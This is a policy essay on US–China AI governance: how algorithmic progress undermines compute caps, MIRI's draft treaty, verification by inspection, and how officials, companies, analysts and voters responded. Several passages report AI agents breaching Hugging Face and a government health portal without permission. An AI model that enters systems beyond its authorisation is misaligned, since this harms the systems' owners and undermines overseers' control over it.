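Better algorithms would shorten the wait. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run that starts a year from now needs only a third of the compute, and the hidden project could complete it in 10 months. Including the year's delay, it would finish in 22 months instead of 30. More generally, a project that waits w years before it starts will finish after this many months:

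12w + 30 / 3^w

The best wait is about 11 months, for a total of about 22 months. Waiting two years would raise the total to 27 months. A project that could apply each improvement during training would finish in a little over 14 months.

The formula also shows how much governments would gain by finding more of the hidden chips. In the Plan A scenario, the hidden project has about 0.25 per cent of the world's compute.

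| Hidden share of world compute | Starting at once | Waiting for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 months | 22 months |
| 0.25% | 120 months | 37 months |
| 0.1% | 300 months | 47 months |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips would delay the project by only 25 months, the time algorithms take to become ten times as efficient. If algorithms didn't improve, the project would take ten times as long.

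Slowing algorithmic progress can therefore be as useful as finding chips. If algorithms improved by only 50 per cent a year, the project with 1 per cent of world compute would gain nothing by waiting and would need the full 30 months. If they improved threefold a year, inspectors would have to find about half of the project's chips to cause the same delay. For this reason, Plan A calls for most progress during the pause to come from greater computing power.

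The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade covers all the research a hidden project would need, while the illustration is of one training run by a project that already has the methods. The illustration is more relevant to the later years of an agreement, when the open projects might have published most of those methods.

Governments would have to tighten limits on compute over time. If training became three times as efficient each year, a training run within a fixed limit would achieve as much after four years as one 81 times as large would today. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to cut it by two-thirds every year and monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

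### A stricter draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement starts with much lower limits than Plan A and would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

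The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 10^15 useful calculations a second, they would need about two years to reach the upper limit, so breaking the ban with a legal private cluster would be slow. They would reach the lower limit in about a week, so governments would have to trust the owners of small clusters to ask for approval.

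If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the upper limit would have to fall to 10^22 in just over four years. Someone with sixteen H100s could then break the ban in a week, and governments would have to monitor even smaller clusters. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues propose also banning research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people with modest computers might be able to break it.

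The draft depends as much as Plan A does on finding hidden data centres. A secret site with 100,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in about three hours. Scher and colleagues propose looking for such sites by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers' accounts. They also propose challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspected site.

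MIRI's rules would be easier than Plan A's to check inside known data centres, because inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training new models from using existing ones. Plan A would also require governments to monitor large training runs and judge whether the methods were dangerous. MIRI's scheme could start sooner, because inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitors. But it would be more intrusive outside large data centres, since it would cover any university or small company with more than half a million dollars' worth of chips.

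Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they warned that new ways of developing AI could weaken it. They also thought that an agreement between only the US and China would fail within a couple of years, when developers elsewhere caught up. Inspectors would eventually need access to data centres in many other countries.

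### What rivals can safely share

American and Chinese engineers would have to work together on much of this technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of such work. Joint safety research could make AI more powerful, help one country more than the other or reveal sensitive information. It could also give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly built equipment.

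Some safety research is particularly hard to separate from progress in AI. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments to teach a model how to behave. This makes models safer but also makes them perform better. The researchers found that research on verification and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation.

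This finding covers research into inspection methods, which is much less sensitive than inspection itself. Chinese engineers could help design a network tap without seeing any of OpenAI's data. But MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuous access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Aschenbrenner's warning about algorithmic secrets applies here, because an inspector could memorize some of them.

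The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem between rivals. It let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Before a flight, the host country could check that the aircraft carried only the agreed sensors and that they recorded no more detail than allowed, or it could supply its own aircraft instead. Letting a host examine a network tap would serve the same purpose. But the US left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, so good inspection rules can't keep an agreement in force once relations have broken down.

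### The nuclear precedent

Brundage and Werner expect the US and China to verify their commitments mainly by tracking the use of computing power. They suggest the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as inspiration.

In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Fourteen years later the US still hadn't ratified it, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Soviet officials preferred to use distant seismometers, but the Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and measure how quickly the shock wave crushed it.

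The two governments agreed to try both methods. Soviet scientists took their instruments to a test in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists took theirs to a test at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

The US and China could test AI inspections in the same way before either country depended on them. Each could set up a small data centre and run both chatbot traffic and concealed training there. Visiting engineers would use their own taps to try to tell the two apart. If the host used only published models and fake customer data, it would risk few secrets.

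Routine inspections of AI would be much harder than the ones in 1988. The scientists at Nevada and Semipalatinsk had to measure the size of one explosion at a known place and time. AI inspectors would have to watch chips continuously, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Limiting nuclear tests also did little harm to either economy, whereas thousands of ordinary businesses would depend on the data centers under inspection.

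Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Once a government has trained a dangerous model, it can store copies anywhere, and inspectors could not prove that it had deleted them all. Inspectors would therefore have to catch forbidden training before it finished.

Promises about how a country uses AI are even harder to check. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if the leaders had written it down, either country could later remove the human from the decision by changing its software, which would leave inspectors nothing physical to count.

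The instruments used in 1988 measured an explosion from outside the bomb. A network tap would record much more valuable information, including customers' messages and perhaps the methods a company used to build its AI. Hashes and isolated computers might protect this information, but both countries would be trusting new equipment with their most valuable commercial secrets.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman agrees that outsiders can observe chip factories, power supplies and large data centres more easily than ordinary software development. He doubts that this makes Plan A politically realistic but thinks some cooperation is possible. His suggestions include advance notifications and limited access to civilian data centres that governments have declared. Both could begin before Amodo finishes its memory wipes.

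The US and the Soviet Union took 16 years to bring their treaty into force after signing it. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Governments that took his forecast seriously would need to start jointly testing inspection equipment before agreeing on what to limit.

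## How far the rebuttals persuaded governments, security analysts and the public

Joint tests of inspection equipment need two governments that want an agreement. By November 2026 Adler, Brundage and Werner had been arguing for about 18 months that the US should work with China on the dangers of AI, and Kokotajlo's group had published its own terms for a deal. Officials might read such arguments, cite them, change what they say in public, or change government policy. Each of these effects is harder to trace to an author than the one before, because an official who is already worried may reach the same conclusion independently. Dates narrow the possibilities, since an essay can't have caused a policy that came before it. When a company changes its mind a few weeks after an accident, the accident is a more likely cause than something published the previous year.

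### How the race framing took hold in Washington

The critics started late, after the race argument had already reached government. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer's history of the race framing retells the story and describes many similar appeals. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

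The government adopted the idea in stages. In 2021 Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared the next month, Transformer reports, policy circles increasingly believed that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first permanent dominance. Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, so he probably organised beliefs that many officials already held, and a strict test of influence would reduce the credit given to both him and his critics.

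That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a definition closer to superintelligence. The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner's influence, but Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison seven years earlier.

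The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's advice on the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules. The first line of the plan, published that summer, describes the US as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

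An argument can be true even if companies profit from it, and Transformer accepts that some people who make this one sincerely believe it. Transformer's own account isn't neutral either, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind it, calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

Under Trump, the meaning of the race also changed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than China's. They still described a race, but for customers rather than AGI. Adler's main point, that the race has no finish line, is therefore a weak reply to them, because competition for customers never had one and still gives companies good reasons to hurry.

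By September 2026 senior officials were again talking as if a lead in AI could decide everything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the Chinese, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). When a group of Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess and pass AI safeguards, he answered that hasty rules would make the US "lose the race to China", CBS News reported. Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and declared in the same post that whoever wins AI wins.

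"We can't pause," Bessent said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He didn't say that racing was safe. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that American officials think AI is risky but worry more about technological competition when it comes to China. To change Bessent's mind, the critics would have to convince him that China might pause, which more evidence of AI's dangers wouldn't do.

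### Who read the critics

"AI 2027" has the most senior known reader of any of the critics' texts, Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read it and that the subject worried him. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

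Vance had read "AI 2027" and taken it seriously, but he still gave much the same reason for not stopping that Bessent gave 16 months later. The scenario may even have encouraged that response. In it, Chinese spies steal an American company's model and the two countries then race each other towards disaster, so a reader could finish it wanting better security at the laboratories. Adler's "Contain and verify", published the same week as the interview, directly addresses Vance's question. Kokotajlo's group did not publish a full answer of its own until July 2026.

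Plan A, the successor to "AI 2027", got a mixed reception. Semafor said that "AI 2027" had drawn attention in technology and politics around the world, but that Plan A read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. It still liked the plan's optimism and thought a promise of prosperity might win over more people than fear had. People who want AI to advance faster had already attacked the plan as the work of "doomers". Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group was aiming more for careful analysis than persuasion, and that it would probably annoy many people with clumsy framing.

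Adler and Brundage reached a more specialised audience. RAND and Perry World House commissioned Brundage's chapter on war and AGI, and the Financial Times quoted Adler on OpenAI's shortened safety tests. This shows that people who inform policy took both men seriously. It is weaker evidence that their essays on China persuaded anyone, because the newspaper quoted Adler about his experience of testing, not his views on containment. Officials also seldom say where they got an idea, so someone in government could have drawn heavily on either essay without any public trace.

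### The companies change their tone

The clearest changes of stated position came from inside the industry in September 2026. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. By mid-September the heads of both companies had called for slower development.

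The dates suggest that something other than the critics' essays caused this turn against haste, although it resembles their case. Adler's and Brundage and Werner's essays came out in the spring of 2025. If they had persuaded the companies, some sign of it should have appeared over the following year, but in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The turn against haste came within weeks of the breach of Hugging Face, which showed that OpenAI couldn't fully control its own agents. Curi and colleagues say the breach made fears inside OpenAI concrete. The essays may have helped people describe what they then saw, but a chief scientist hardly needed them when he could read his own company's incident reports.

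Pressure from current staff is another explanation. Hubinger and his colleagues are expensive to replace, and a company that loses them over safety also loses some of its ability to compete. Coxon complained about two American companies racing each other, and he could have made the same complaint even if China had no AI industry.

Amodei agreed that haste is dangerous but did not accept the critics' remedy. CBS News reported that, in the essay calling for a slowdown, he also wanted the US and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down safely. This is nearly the same as Aschenbrenner's safety premise. Nothing in Amodei's proposal suggests that the critics convinced him such a lead would be hard to keep or might provoke Beijing.

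There are also reasons to doubt how far the companies will act on these statements. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, wrote that technology firms have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". The fund's spending on future safety bills will be better evidence than any essay of a change of mind.

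Alexandr Wang had promoted the race loudly, but on 22 November 2026, by then Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to VOA, he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over something a thousand times smarter, and said researchers would have to leave the "default path". This was a smaller change than it looks, because in March 2025, two months after his newspaper advertisement, Wang had put his name to "Superintelligence Strategy", which already discussed loss of control. He has shifted his emphasis from beating China to keeping control, but he could still want America to win.

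Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted Wang's essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which goes further than Adler, Brundage or Werner do. She was responding to a warning from a senior executive, which suggests that people still building the technology can now reach politicians at least as easily as those who left.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

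The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI well before most of these warnings, and reached an agreement before the critics published their main essays on China. Their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Under Trump the talks resumed slowly. In the spring of 2026 conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. Bessent wrote then that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the US set the global standard, Transformer reported. In May, after Trump met Xi in Beijing, China announced that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI. The White House didn't confirm the agreement, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic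 and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited by CBS News.

The White House did confirm one in September, after the next summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The two sides also agreed on the channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. According to China's account of the meeting, summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

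In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to use the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Six days after the speech, the US restricted China's access to American chips in overseas data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, and required exporters to get licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US.

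The meeting lasted an hour. Its only announced result on AI was the understanding on human control of military decisions that Bessent described on television the next day. Press coverage from Shenzhen mentions no separate session of the dialogue. China's account said both countries should keep AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, as the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) pointed out. Bessent didn't say whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

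These steps come close to what Brundage and Werner recommended. The US is competing hard, as its chip rule shows, while talking to China about accidents and misuse. If Bessent's exchange of test methods goes ahead, that would be more than most people expected from this administration. But the resemblance doesn't show that Brundage and Werner influenced the policy. Rivals have used hotlines since the 1960s, so Bessent could have thought of one while preparing for the summit, without reading AI Frontiers.

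Two other explanations are better supported. The first is the year's accidents. VOA quoted the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo as saying that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. OpenAI's agents had just done this to Hugging Face, and Australia later said that one had breached a government health portal. These accidents probably helped shape the incident channel, but they can't have started the dialogue, because by China's account Trump and Xi agreed to it in May, before the Hugging Face breach.

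Summit diplomacy explains the dialogue better. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and expected to meet again in Miami in December. They agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended a trade truce to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both leaders needed results to announce at each meeting, and talks about AI safety required little of either. Trump had put off tougher limits on chips, explaining to reporters that nobody wants to insult China just before arriving there.

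None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he added that "we have to watch it". Critics who asked for talks have got some of what they wanted, but those who asked for a verified slowdown have so far got nothing.

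### What security analysts accepted

Analysts have mostly accepted that accidents are dangerous and that the two governments should talk about them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems, which is close to Adler's own worry. Her colleague Kyle Chan expected the channel to cover accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a runaway cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council agreed with Trump and Xi that armies need clear limits on what machines may decide. He expected AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly until a catastrophe forced governments to reconsider. He also complained that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, which general warnings about racing do little to provide.

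Analysts are much more doubtful about limits. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's modest results might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. He said the US leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes bargaining harder because a country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits that would stop it. Brundage and Werner start from a similar fact but conclude that the US should negotiate because it can't keep China out. McGuire still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

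Contributors to the RAND and Perry World House volume were similarly split. Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence supports Adler's claim that reaching AGI first would settle little, while Mueller doubts that American restraint would reassure Beijing. Brundage's co-authors agreed with parts of the critics' analysis but did not adopt their policy.

Some people who work on China's AI policy are also looking for alternatives to a grand bargain. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or a large international agreement "might not be the right frame" for talking to Chinese companies and officials. She suggested sharing cybersecurity practices, keeping AI away from terrorists and holding low-level technical talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks in its own interest, whatever the other does.

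Sheehan's idea needs no inspectors and very little trust, but it doesn't address the hardest problem. A government acting only in its own interest will fix dangers it can reduce without falling behind, such as badly secured test environments. It will be much slower to give up a dangerous line of research that might put it ahead, which is where Kokotajlo thinks an agreement is needed.

### What Americans told pollsters

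Most Americans want AI developed cautiously, and they wanted this before the accidents of 2026. In a Fox News survey published in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

Choosing between care and speed is fairly easy, but other pollsters got less consistent answers when they made it plainer that caution could mean falling behind. Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 about stricter regulation that might lose the US its lead over China. A majority still preferred the stricter rules, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In September, however, respondents to a Politico poll split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and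 perhaps fall behind, even though 63 per cent of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard (2026) noted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. One poll asked about regulation and the other about slowing down, so the results don't prove that opinion shifted between April and September, but they suggest that fear of extinction doesn't automatically make people willing to fall behind.

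People also hold both views at once. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September, in which most said the US must develop AI faster than China, yet Americans generally wanted development to slow down. These answers are compatible if the US can slow down and remain ahead, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. Someone who holds both views accepts the argument against haste but still wants the US to stay ahead of China.

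In an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, respondents rated several goals separately. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called it important for the US to be the leader in AI. But 54 per cent of Republicans in the September poll also thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 76 per cent of Democrats, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

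The public's caution has put little pressure on either party. In the same poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. A politician who ignores that caution loses little if voters don't expect the other party to do better.

The accidents may have changed public opinion less than they changed the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac described this as little changed since March, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's breaches became public in between. The question is about daily life, so it might miss a growing fear of rogue AI, but the result gives little sign that the summer's events turned the public against AI.

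Quinnipiac also found that 86 per cent of respondents supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. When asked about pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

None of these questions offered the option the critics propose, an agreement that would slow both countries and let each check on the other. Respondents could choose only between caution and speed, or between rules and leadership. A fair question would describe such a deal, mention that China might cheat, and let people compare it with racing and with slowing down alone. Until someone asks it, support for a slowdown shouldn't be read as trust in Beijing, or a wish to stay ahead as opposition to a deal.

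### Which of the critics' arguments travelled

Some scholars support the claim that reaching AGI first would settle little, but hardly any senior officials do. Trump and Bessent contradict it outright. Krishnan and Sacks stopped describing the race as having a finish line, but only because they didn't expect AGI soon. Adler and Aschenbrenner, who otherwise disagree, both do expect it soon.

The claim that an American lead can't last has become confused as it spread. Chris Hyams, a former head of the jobs website Indeed who sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI rules, attacked the race framing in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams 2026). He argued that China isn't close to catching up. Its companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and advance largely by copying American models, so they would probably slow down if the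 Americans did. Brundage and Werner, by contrast, oppose the race because they think China will get powerful AI anyway. A hawk can use either claim against the other. The two are compatible only if China can follow closely but can't easily lead, which most of the measurements suggest.

The idea that American talk provokes China has some support in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had pointed to the plan's first line and said it made life very hard for those in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, from someone with an interest in softer American language. In Washington, Bessent's wish to prevent misunderstandings reflects a mild version of the same concern, but it hasn't changed how the president talks.

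By late 2026, the argument about accidents seems to have persuaded more people than the case that Beijing could be held to a deal. The accident argument appears in essays by Pachocki, Amodei and Wang, in the polls and in the incident channel. Few people with any power defend the case for a deal. Bessent rejects it, Vance doubted it, Amodei would rather negotiate from a long lead, and several analysts who want more contact with China don't expect that contact to produce limits.

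In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own, so "accident" is too narrow a name for the most widespread worry. The critics may also deserve little credit for voters' caution, which predated the breaches, or for the companies' change of tone, which came soon after them.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the case for a deal. An accident can persuade people quickly, but nobody can see whether a treaty works until governments sign one, and engineers haven't finished the equipment needed to verify compliance. Bessent says that the Chinese won't pause, but a president who opposes any "globalist" regulation is unlikely to have asked Xi to pause on equal terms. How Beijing would answer such an offer is still unknown, and American officials have little reason to find out if they think the answer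 is obvious.

People who accept the danger of accidents but don't believe in a deal can still support safety rules for American companies and tighter controls on chips for China, which together would slow the Americans without giving away the lead. Amodei's position is close to this, and perhaps the public's is too. Washington tightened the chip controls in November 2026, but the safety accord that six American companies had signed with the White House in September was still voluntary.
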